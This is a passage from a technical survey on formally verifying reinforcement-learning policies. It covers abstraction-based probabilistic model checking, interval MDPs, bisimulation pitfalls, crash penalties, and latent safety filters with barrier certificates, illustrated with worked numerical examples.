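- From the sub-box below 3,200, a single downshift (probability 0.8) leads to between 4,200 and 4,480 RPM, which is safe. A double downshift (probability 0.2) leads to between 5,880 and 6,272, and that box gets the label *fail*.
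- From the sub-box above 3,200, the engine stays where it is, and the probability of failure is 0.

The maximum is 0.2, so that is the bound for the whole box. It is exact for an engine at 3,100 RPM, which a double downshift takes to 6,076. For an engine at 3,050 it is a false alarm, because a double downshift takes it only to 5,978. Halving the box once is enough to prove everything above 3,250 safe, but it takes four halvings to prove the same for the lowest piece, from 3,000 to about 3,031.

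Bacci and Parker's main theorem says that the bound always errs in this direction. For every real state s in an abstract state ŝ,

Pr(s reaches failure within k steps) ≤ Pr_max(ŝ reaches *fail* within k steps)

The inequality follows by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, it holds because any box that contains a failure state is labeled *fail*. With k steps left, the real state lies in one of the sub-boxes. Each of its successors lies inside the matching abstract successor and has the same probability, and the inequality holds there for k − 1 steps by assumption. So the choice for this sub-box gives a failure probability at least as high as the real one, and the maximum over all choices cannot be lower.

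The 2020 experiments covered a pendulum with two state variables and a pole balanced on a cart with four. The policies had three layers of 64 units. On a four-core desktop computer, Bacci and Parker could look seven steps ahead. The pendulum model grew to about 160,000 abstract states, and to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart model had up to 75,000. The runs took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound was zero, so no failure can happen within seven steps of starting there. But training episodes on both tasks could last up to 1,000 steps.

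The horizon is short because the model grows exponentially with the number of steps. If every box had just two sub-boxes and each of those had two possible outcomes, one starting box would lead to 4⁷ = 16,384 boxes after seven steps.

### Interval MDPs and policies that choose at random

The sub-boxes depend on the policy choosing a single action in each state. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train policies that give every action a probability, and these probabilities change smoothly from state to state. The policy might shift down 2% of the time in one corner of a box and 10% in another. However finely we cut the box, the probability will still vary within each piece.

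Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. For every abstract state ŝ and action a they compute a lower limit π_L and an upper limit π_U such that

π_L(ŝ, a) ≤ π(s, a) ≤ π_U(ŝ, a) for every state s in ŝ

This is a covering condition for the policy, to go with the one for the environment. When the model checker solves the interval MDP, it assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow, subject to their adding up to 1. Suppose an abstract state has three successors, with these ranges:

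| Successor | Range | Probability of failure from there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The lower limits account for 0.7 of the probability. The checker assigns the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous successor first. A gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and B gets the last 0.1. The bound is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. Repeating this calculation backwards from the last step is called robust value iteration.

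MILP can bound the network's raw scores for each action but not the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities, so the method bounds the scores and then converts those bounds into bounds on the probabilities. If the resulting range is too wide for some action, the method splits the abstract state. Abstract states can also be shapes other than boxes, such as octagons, whose sloping sides often follow the policy's behavior more closely. To save time, the method can optionally replace a new abstract state with an earlier, larger one that contains it.

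The table shows some of the 2022 results. In the first task, an agent hits a ball with a paddle so that it never stops bouncing. In the second, a car must not run into the one ahead.

| Task | Steps | Shape | Shortcut | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
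| Cruise control | 7 | boxes, wide ranges | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, narrower ranges | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes, wide ranges | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The three bouncing-ball rows concern the same policy and starting region. The octagons prove that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the 0.63 is entirely a false alarm. Boxes combined with the shortcut produced large abstract states that overlapped the unsafe region. For cruise control, the true figure is known only to be at most 0.031. The horizons were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours, and finer settings for the pendulum ran out of time.

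If the environment is already a finite MDP, a state abstraction isn't necessary. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) runs the policy network in each reachable state, records the exact action probabilities, and checks the resulting Markov chain. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of reachable states, not on the network's internal structure.

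Ranges can also express ignorance about the environment. Classical abstraction requires complete knowledge of the system, as Coppola (2026) notes in *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees*, but engineers often have plenty of data and no such knowledge. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) estimates the ranges from samples. The policy is then guaranteed to satisfy its specification with at least a stated probability, unless the samples are misleading, which has a small probability of its own. In *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, a transition's lower limit is the smallest probability over all states in the region and all dynamics that are plausible given the data, and its upper limit is the largest. These ranges narrow as the robot collects more data.

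A model checker's result can depend on whether the range given for a transition's probability includes zero. If a robot keeps trying a door and each attempt works with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the door will eventually open with probability 1. If the range is 0 to 0.1, in the worst case the door never opens. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes such zeros to cautious over-approximation, which can enlarge the set of reachable states and so add transitions that nobody has observed.

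### Methods since 2022

Some newer methods do without an explicit list of abstract states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) checks whether a neural controller can reach an unsafe state from anywhere in a starting set. Disturbances are limited in size but have no probabilities assigned to them. The method chains copies of the controller and the dynamics, one per time step, into a single graph. Each nonlinear part gets an upper and a lower linear bound, and a graphics processor propagates these bounds through the graph. Where the resulting bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the range of a state variable or fixes whether a particular neuron is active.

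Treating all steps as one graph preserves the links between them. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Box methods make this kind of error at every step, and the errors build up. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier solvers, but they still call scalability the central obstacle and say that existing solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

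Another approach is to find a certificate, a function V of the state that proves safety without following any runs. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a neural network as the certificate and then verify it. Suppose V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, is at least 100,000 in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. Then, however many steps the system takes, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 100,000, the limit that Van Wesel and Goodloe proposed for the gearbox.

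The verifier can test V only at a finite grid of points, and it uses a bound on how steeply V can change to cover the points in between. A function that rises from 1 to 100,000 is steep, so the grid has to be very fine. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 11.5.

These methods are hard to compare because, as Marzari and colleagues observe, checks over many steps have no standard benchmarks. For methods that rely on a discrete abstraction of the environment, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that the abstraction can be faithful, and adds that such abstractions tend to explode in size.

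### Abstract states made of yes-or-no statements

Predicate abstraction places boundaries where the property depends on them, rather than at regular intervals as a grid does. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the state, such as "the engine speed is at least 4,286 RPM", and an abstract state is a combination of answers. With that predicate and "the engine speed is above 6,000 RPM", the gearbox has three abstract states, since the fourth combination is impossible. These are enough to determine whether a single downshift is safe, which the eleven bins could not do. But they would be a poor basis for learning to accelerate, because they put 1,000 and 4,000 RPM in the same state.

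In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann apply predicate abstraction to neural policies for planning problems. Their state variables are bounded integers, and their predicates are linear constraints supplied by a person. To decide whether the abstract model has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B, a solver checks whether A contains a concrete state where the policy chooses an action that leads to B. One such state is enough to include the transition, so the abstraction is sound.

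The search takes a lot of computation because each query includes the whole neural network. Using a general SMT solver for every test almost never worked. The team got much further by first treating the integers as real numbers, which let them use Marabou, a solver specialized for neural networks. If Marabou finds no real solution, there is no integer solution either. If it finds a solution that is not an integer, such as x = 2.4, the algorithm tries again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3.

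The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each, and each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The results, published in 2022, varied a great deal between problems:

- In Blocksworld, where the policy rearranges stacks of blocks and must not put too many on the table, the method proved the policies safe from every abstract starting state.
- In a sliding-tile puzzle with forbidden tile positions, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe.
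- In Racetrack, where a car must not hit a wall, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every single state, at which point there was no abstraction left.

Listing all reachable states took less than a second per policy in Racetrack but ran out of memory on every other problem. Abstraction therefore helps when there are too many states to list and the property depends on only some of the variables. In Blocksworld, for example, each block has a moving cost, which rises when a move fails. The proofs succeeded once the predicates described everything except these costs, even for a policy trained to take them into account. An abstraction without costs was enough to prove that policy safe, but an agent could not use it to learn which moves have low costs.

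Fixing the policy also left far fewer abstract states reachable, because a policy takes only one of the available actions in each state. With large sets of predicates, this sometimes made checking the policy faster than checking the problem without a policy, even though the network also had to be analyzed.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the hand-written predicates as the method's main weakness. The method also needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the problem. Vinzent and colleagues name automatic refinement as the next step, and note that it would have to find predicates that separate states by what the network does in them.

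### When the policy sees through a camera

For a policy that relies on a camera, the covering condition seems impossible to meet, because nobody can write down all the images a given state might produce. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids modeling images. In the systems it considers, a network estimates the physical state from an image, a known controller chooses an action from the estimate, and known dynamics determine the next state, so only the errors in the estimate need to be modeled.

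Each abstract state is a pair of tiles, one for the true state and one for the estimate. Because the true state is part of the pair, labels such as "has hit the barrier" keep their meaning. To measure how often each error occurs, the team places the system in every tile, collects 100 or 200 estimates, and turns the counts into confidence intervals. An error that occurs in 5 of 100 images gets a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which the method widens because it estimates several error probabilities at once. These intervals become the transition ranges of an interval MDP.

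Their first theorem guarantees, with a confidence of, say, 95% that the data were representative, that the system behaves safely with at least the probability that the model checker computes. This assumes that the data and the later runs come from the same environment, with the same lighting, weather and camera. The model also treats the image noise at each step as independent of the noise at other steps. If the estimate is badly wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of five bad estimates in a row is 1 in 100,000, but if a lasting smear on the lens causes the errors, it is close to 10%.

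Two details of the published algorithms could also cause the covering condition to fail. The intervals include only errors that occurred at least once in a tile, and an error with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 images. The algorithm for computing possible successors runs the controller only at the corners of each tile, so it can miss an action that a neural controller chooses only in the middle. Peper and colleagues compared the abstract model with recorded runs and found that the model covered all of them, with about five times as many transitions as the recordings.

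The extra transitions weaken the bounds. In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers. The guaranteed probability of success from ten starting positions was between 69% and 84%, but the agent succeeded every time in tests under the same conditions. In a separate comparison, smaller tiles raised the guarantee sharply, from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5.

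The other test was the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The guarantee was 99.9% for a car at position 0.2 with the goal at 0.45. But the car was already moving toward the goal at its top speed of 0.07 per step, so it was only a few steps away.

For a new environment, the team collects new data and scores each tile by how plausible it is that the new error probabilities still lie within the old ranges. The overall score is the median over all tiles. In the waypoint task, it was between 0.65 and 0.78 when conditions had not changed. It fell to 0 when a constant error of 2.45 units or more shifted the estimates and reduced the success rate to about 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of this comparison because they could not establish whether those environments still matched the model. Since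 the overall score is a median, it may hardly change if the estimates go wrong only in the few tiles next to a barrier.

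## How merging states that are equal for learning can hide a safety violation

Two states can be interchangeable for a learner but very different for a verifier. The four small examples below show how, using numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

### Case 1: equal value, unequal risk

In state A, the action "go" always earns 10. In state B, it earns 20 with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a crash that earns 0. In both states, "wait" ends the episode with 0. The optimal value of "go" is 10 in A and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 in B, so an abstraction that preserves optimal values merges the two states. Merging them doesn't reduce the learner's expected reward, because "go" is the best action in both.

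The merged state now needs a crash probability. Abel and colleagues define abstract rewards and transitions as weighted averages over the merged states. As *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the choice of weights is free, so many abstract MDPs fit the same merge. In a model estimated from data, as in the gearbox's bin 8, the weights depend on how often the agent visited each state. If a share w of the visits were to B, "go" has these figures in the merged state:

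expected reward = (1 − w) × 10 + w × 10 = 10

crash probability = (1 − w) × 0 + w × 0.5 = w/2

The weight w cancels out of the reward, so a bad choice of w would not show up in the learner's results. The merged state's crash probability, however, depends only on w. If 99% of the data comes from A, that probability is 0.005 and the model satisfies a limit of 0.01, even though the true crash probability in B is 0.5.

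The 0.005 is correct as an average, since over 1,000 visits in the same proportions, 10 would be to B and about 5 would end in a crash. But a PCTL formula is true or false of a particular state, and the proportions can change. Suppose the agent reaches A by one road and B by another, and the road to B earns 0.1 more because it is slightly shorter. In training, the agent mostly took the road to A. The optimal policy always takes the road to B and crashes in half of its runs, but the crash probability in the model is still 0.005 because both roads lead to the same merged state.

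A sound abstraction would give the crash probability as a range from 0 to 0.5 and use the upper bound. It would therefore reject "go" in the merged state, which is correct for B but a false alarm for A. The only policy that passes waits in both states and earns no reward. If the abstraction had kept A and B separate, the agent could have chosen "go" in A and waited in B, earning 10 in A with no risk of a crash.

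### Case 2: parked and crashed

"Parked" and "crashed" both end the episode with zero reward. Whether bisimulation merges them depends on which properties it requires two states to share. Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Milner and Park with introducing it around 1980. The original models had no rewards, as *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes, and Givan and colleagues added them for MDPs. Many definitions in reinforcement learning, such as the one in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), now mention rewards but not labels.

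There is also a graded version, the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. For a fixed policy, the distance between states s and t satisfies

d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ W(P(· | s), P(· | t))

W is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. "Parked" and "crashed" both have reward 0 and lead only to themselves, so the equation becomes d = γd, and its only solution for γ below 1 is d = 0. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a version covering all actions limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ. This makes the version useful for learning, but it also puts "parked" and "crashed" at distance zero.

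Merging "parked" and "crashed" also affects which earlier states can be merged, because the chance of reaching one rather than the other no longer matters. In a model that records only the expected reward of each action, "go" has an expected reward of 10 in both A and B and leads with certainty to the merged state "episode over". Even bisimulation, the finest of the usual criteria for learning, therefore merges A and B. It would distinguish them only if the model gave the reward of 20 on arrival in a separate state.

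Model checkers use a definition with labels. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, state it as two conditions on any matched states s and t:

l(s) = l(t)

P(s)(C) = P(t)(C) for every class C of matched states

Here l(s) is the set of labels that are true in s. "Crashed" has a label that "parked" lacks, so the two states stay separate. "Go" leads to a crash with probability 0.5 from B and 0 from A, so A and B also stay separate. This definition preserves every state formula of PCTL*, an extension of PCTL, and model checkers such as Storm use it to shrink models before checking them. But it only preserves properties built from the chosen labels. If the battery level has no label, the abstraction may still merge a state where the battery is full with one where it is empty.

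### Case 3: a small error over a long run

Exact bisimulation is fragile, since a tiny change in one probability can separate two states that used to match. Learned models therefore need a tolerance. Suppose that matching states have the same labels and that their transition probabilities differ by at most ε = 0.001 per step. For any property of the first k steps, the probabilities in the real system and the model then differ by at most

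1 − (1 − ε)^k

We can see why by running the system and the model side by side, with their random choices paired so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they move to matching states with probability at least 1 − ε, so they still match after k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. Matching states have the same labels, so the property can hold in one run and fail in the other only if the two have stopped matching.

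| Steps | Largest difference in probability | Weight of a reward at that step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.00004 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | practically 0 |

The error reaches this bound when a part fails with probability 0.001 at each step but its failure probability in the model is 0. After 1,000 steps, the part has failed with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63, while the probability in the model is still 0. In other systems the bound is too pessimistic because it assumes the largest possible error throughout, even though runs that have already reached the goal can't add to the error. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains this for a related bound. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) proves that the error for formulas with a step limit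 grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

Discounted value is much less sensitive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives a total error, as a share of the highest possible value, of at most

γε / (1 − γ + γε)

With ε = 0.001, this is 0.9% for γ = 0.9 and 9% for γ = 0.99. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) also directly analyzes how probability errors build up, and obtains a bound on value error that is tight, including its constants. Discounting keeps the error small by giving little weight to rewards far in the future. It also gives little weight to a crash at step 1,000, but a safety requirement treats that crash the same as one at step 1.

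Without a time limit, ε alone does not bound the difference in failure probability. Suppose one state never changes, another moves to failure with probability 0.001 per step, and a third moves to failure or to safety with probability 0.0005 each. Their one-step probabilities differ by at most 0.001, but they eventually fail with probability 0, 1 and ½ respectively. Spork and colleagues give an example with the same three figures and describe a remedy, which is to label every state from which failure is impossible. The difference in failure probability is then at most ε times the expected number of steps until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe. If that takes 1,000 steps on average, keeping the error within the gearbox's limit of 1 in 100,000 requires an ε of 10⁻⁸. Ruling out an event that rare with 95% confidence requires about 300 million trials in each state without observing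 it.

Small differences can also add up across states. Spork and colleagues describe a row of n + 1 states, each within 1/n of the next. The probability of moving to a given target in one step is 0 from the first state and 1 from the last. If a procedure merges every state with its neighbor, the first and last states end up in the same abstract state. Requiring every pair in a group to be close would prevent this, but deciding whether two states can share such a group is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

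### Case 4: a grid that is good only for checking

An abstraction can also suit verification but not learning. A robot moves along a 10-metre shelf in steps of 0.1 metres and must not fall off either end. Its charging dock is at 4.5 metres. A grid of ten one-metre cells is well suited to checking that the robot stays on the shelf. The ends of the shelf are cell boundaries, so the labels are exact, and any policy that moves inward in the two end cells is safe.

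But to reach the dock, the robot has to move right from 4.2 metres and left from 4.8, and these positions share a cell. Suppose the policy moves right in that cell and toward the cell everywhere else. A robot that comes from the left will dock, but one that comes from the right will move back and forth between 5.0 and 4.9 forever. If the policy moves left in the cell instead, the robot from the right docks and the one from the left doesn't. If the starting positions are spread evenly, the better of the two policies docks in about 55% of runs. The model checker correctly finds both policies safe.

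Here, splitting one cell at 4.5 metres solves the problem. If nobody knows where the best action changes, the whole grid has to be finer, which soon becomes impractical as dimensions are added. With ten bins per dimension, a system with four state variables needs 10⁴ cells, and a latent of 192 numbers needs 10¹⁹². *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a 401 by 301 grid, about 120,000 cells, for a simulated satellite with just two state variables.

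### Which properties survive a merge

Whether a result about the abstract model also holds for the real system depends on the property being verified and on what the merged states have in common.

| Result to carry over | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| The abstract model's optimal policy is also optimal in the real system | merged states have the same optimal value for every action |
| The system never reaches an unsafe state | cautious labels, and abstract transitions that cover all real ones |
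| The probability of failure within k steps, to within 1 − (1 − ε)^k | the same labels, and step probabilities within ε |
| Every PCTL formula, exactly | the same labels and the same step probabilities |

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a common framework for questions of this kind. They treat an environment as a machine that shows an observation o(s) in each state s and moves to a random next state when it receives an action. An encoder φ is a homomorphism if there is an abstract machine that satisfies two equations for every state s, action a and abstract state z′:

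o_Z(φ(s)) = o(s)

P_Z(z′ | φ(s), a) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ with φ(s′) = z′

So the abstract machine has to produce the same observations as the original and change state with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the model condition in Li, Walsh and Littman's hierarchy.

Under a fixed policy that chooses actions from the observations, a set of abstract states marked as safe is an invariant if every marked state shows a safe observation and leads, with probability 1, only to marked states. One of their theorems implies what a verifier needs, which is that if the marked states form an invariant of the abstract machine, then the real states that φ maps to them form an invariant of the real system.

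The proof uses only the two equations. If a real state s maps to a marked abstract state, that abstract state shows a safe observation, so by the first equation s does too. The abstract state leads only to marked states, so by the second equation the successors of s also map to marked states. The same argument applies to each later state, so the real system never shows an unsafe observation.

Zhang and colleagues' "safe verification" result shows that if a marking is an invariant of the real system, the matching abstract marking is an invariant too, provided that every abstract state stands for at least one real state. This helps someone who can check the real system and wants to rely on the abstract one, but a verifier usually checks the abstract system and wants to draw conclusions about the real one.

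The framework also explains the first two cases. Merging A and B breaks the second equation once "crashed" is a state of its own. Equal values can hide this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, different immediate rewards and different futures can cancel out. "Parked" and "crashed" satisfy both equations if the reward is the only observation. The theorem then still holds, but nobody can use it to rule out crashes unless the designer includes the safety labels in the observations, because the reward alone doesn't distinguish a crash from parking.

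Another rule in the framework is risky without an exact homomorphism. When a marking is carried from the real system to the abstract one, the rule marks an abstract state as safe if at least one of its real states is safe, whereas a verifier normally requires all of them to be safe. With an exact homomorphism, the two rules agree on the largest invariant because merged states behave alike. In the gearbox, merged states don't behave alike, and the rule would allow a downshift from bin 8 because it is safe at 4,000 RPM. Zhang and colleagues cover only exact homomorphisms so far, and leave approximate ones and a fuller treatment of temporal logic to future work.

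### Whether a large penalty solves the problem

Adding a penalty for crashing solves the problem in case 2, since any penalty separates "crashed" from "parked" under exact bisimulation. But if a collision and an empty battery both carry a penalty of 100, those two states may merge, and a verifier can then no longer check a different limit for each.

In case 1, a penalty of C for a crash lowers the value of "go" to 10 − C/2 in B but leaves it at 10 in A, so A and B no longer merge. Other states with a crash risk can still merge with A. If C is 10, a state where "go" is equally likely to earn 30 or crash has a value of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, so it merges with A. A very large penalty prevents this when the crash probability is 0.5, but not when the probability is small. With C = 1,000 and a crash probability of 1%, a success has to earn only about 20.2 for the value to be 10 again. If the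 abstraction merges states whose values are within 0.01 of each other, the penalty must exceed 1,000 before an extra crash risk of 1 in 100,000 is enough to separate two states.

The penalty may also come too late, after someone has fixed the bins or trained the encoder. In B alone, "wait" becomes the better action once the penalty C exceeds 20. In the merged state, with 99% of the data from A, "go" is worth 10 − 0.005C, so the agent chooses "go" unless C exceeds 2,000. Above that, it waits in A as well and gives up a safe reward of 10. If the data contains no crashes, a penalty of any size has no effect.

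Massiani and colleagues prove that any large enough finite penalty works if the dynamics are deterministic, the acceptable risk is zero, and a doomed system can survive at most T steps. Every optimal policy then avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. But the penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could earn before failing, and discounting shrinks it by a factor of γ^T. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 23 for T = 10, about 2,150 for T = 50 and about 418,000 for T = 100. They therefore advise penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain. In their satellite example, with γ = 0.6, one reward function required a penalty of 111 even though its largest reward was 1.

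A penalty may not single out the best policy when the risk limit is above zero, such as the gearbox's 1 in 100,000. In another of their examples, one action is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. The best policy within the risk limit takes the risky action 10% of the time, but no penalty singles out that policy. If the penalty is below 10, it is optimal to take the risky action every time, and if it is above 10, it is optimal never to take it. At exactly 10, all policies are equally good, including the one that always fails. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) enforces cost limits with penalties, but it first adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, which makes the state description finer.

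For random dynamics, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting and derive a threshold for the penalty:

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C here is controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes more random. With rewards from −0.1 to 1 and D = 50, the threshold is 55 if C = 1 and 5,500 if C = 0.01. Designers rarely know D or C, so the team's algorithm estimates a penalty from the agent's value estimates. A penalty that is too small allows unsafe behavior, and one that is too large slows learning.

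A penalty above the threshold makes the optimal policy minimize the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but we still don't know what that probability is. In one test task, a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time, so even the safest policy may carry some risk. Calculating that risk requires a model that keeps the unsafe states separate.

Discounting adds another obstacle. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no general translation of safety objectives into discounted rewards gives the right optimal policies for every set of transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot choose a penalty that is certain to work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a translation into long-run average reward can work.

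All these results concern exact optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the value function, because the values of safe and doomed states then affect each other. They leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if its value function extrapolates poorly, and recommends measuring cost separately from reward.

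An experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) suggests that the problem also arises in practice. It compared a deep Q-learning agent's value estimates with and without accurate safety information. Without that information, the agent gave all states uniformly low values and failed to distinguish risky states from less risky ones.

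## Measuring how much safety information a learned representation loses

A safety filter checks each action that an agent proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, for example with braking. Many recent filters for robots take only a world model's latent and the proposed action as input. Such a filter treats all states with the same latent alike, so if an action is safe in some of them and unsafe in others, the filter will either allow some accidents or block some safe actions.

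### When a certificate on the latent holds for the real system

A barrier function is a safety certificate that is negative in every unsafe state. The controller never lets it fall below zero, so a system that starts where the function is zero or above stays safe. Barrier functions are hard to find when a system has many state variables, so engineers would like to look for them on the latent instead. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out when a barrier function φ on the latent also keeps the real system safe.

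Suppose that at every step the latent model satisfies

φ(next latent) ≥ (1 − α) φ(current latent)

for some α between 0 and 1. In the model, φ then never falls from a positive value to a negative one. The real system can deviate from the model, and γ is the largest distance between the latent that the model predicts and the latent of the state that actually follows. If φ changes by at most L per unit of distance, each step can cost an extra Lγ. These costs do not add up forever, because the barrier condition pushes φ back toward zero. Once φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, its next value is at least

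−(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ = −Lγ/α

so it can't fall any further. With L = 1, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the lowest possible value is −0.2, ten times the error of a single step.

The real system is therefore safe if only safe states map to latents with φ ≥ −Lγ/α. A safe state that shares its latent with an unsafe one can't be in the certified region.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. Six numbers describe the cars' positions and headings, and the encoder reduces them to three: the relative position and the heading of the controlled car. A disturbance that the latent model leaves out can push the cars together at a speed of up to 1. With L = 1 and α = 2 (the continuous-time version of the theorem allows α above 1), the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the controller aims to keep the cars at least 5 units apart. In a simulation where the disturbance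 always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its goal and kept the required distance. No fiber of this encoder contains both safe and unsafe states, because safety depends only on the relative position, which the designers kept.

A learned encoder has no such assurance, and its γ is also harder to obtain. In a second example, a network compresses the four state variables of a cart-pole into two numbers. Lutkus and colleagues estimated γ at 0.0183 from a grid of states, but say this does not rigorously verify the system. The theorem requires the largest error over all states in the region, and the grid may not include the state where it occurs.

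### How far safety can fall within a fiber

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that the latent model can be perfectly accurate while the real system fails. Their counterexample has two state variables. The encoder keeps x₁, which stays at 0, and drops x₂, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly 0. Safety is

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

where ℓ is a positive constant and a negative h means the state is unsafe. Take ℓ = 0.5 and let x₂ grow by a factor of e per second. If x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1 forever. If it starts at 0.01, h is 1 − 0.005eᵗ after t seconds, which turns negative after about 5.3 seconds. The latent is 0 throughout both runs, and the latent model predicts it without error.

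No runtime monitor on the latent can detect the failure, because its output depends only on the latents and actions so far, which are identical in the safe and unsafe runs. This includes monitors with memory and monitors that track the model's prediction error, which is zero in both runs. Toso and colleagues had already shown, with an encoder that kept only the stable coordinate, that a controller can't correct what its latent omits. This result extends that limitation to monitors. The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues still holds, but it can't certify anything here, because every fiber contains an unsafe state.

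The counterexample depends on three properties of x₂: it never affects the latent, it grows, and safety falls without limit as it grows. Removing any one of them helps:

- If x₂ has a small effect on how the latent moves, a monitor can work backwards from that motion to x₂. But if the effect has strength 0.01, the calculation multiplies any measurement noise by 100.
- If x₂ shrinks by itself, it stays within a limited range, and a large enough margin covers that range.
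- If the harm levels off, so that h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂), the hidden part can never cost more than 0.5, and 0.5 − x₁ is a valid certificate.

To measure the margin, Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect. For each latent z they choose a reference state x_z on its fiber and set

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x on the fiber

The defect is zero if all these states are equally safe. If φ never overstates the safety of the reference state, then for every state x that the system reaches,

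h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest defect on any fiber. The bound follows directly from the definitions, since h(x) is at least h(x_z) − D(z), and h(x_z) is at least φ(z). A guarantee that h stays above zero requires the designer to build both margins into the barrier and then check the barrier condition again.

A second version of the example shows how much the defect can vary while the latent stays the same. The latent and φ are both fixed at 0.5, while x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and settles at 0.5/a, where a is the rate at which deviations decay. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect is 0.4 and h stays at or above 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and h falls toward −0.5, while φ remains 0.5.

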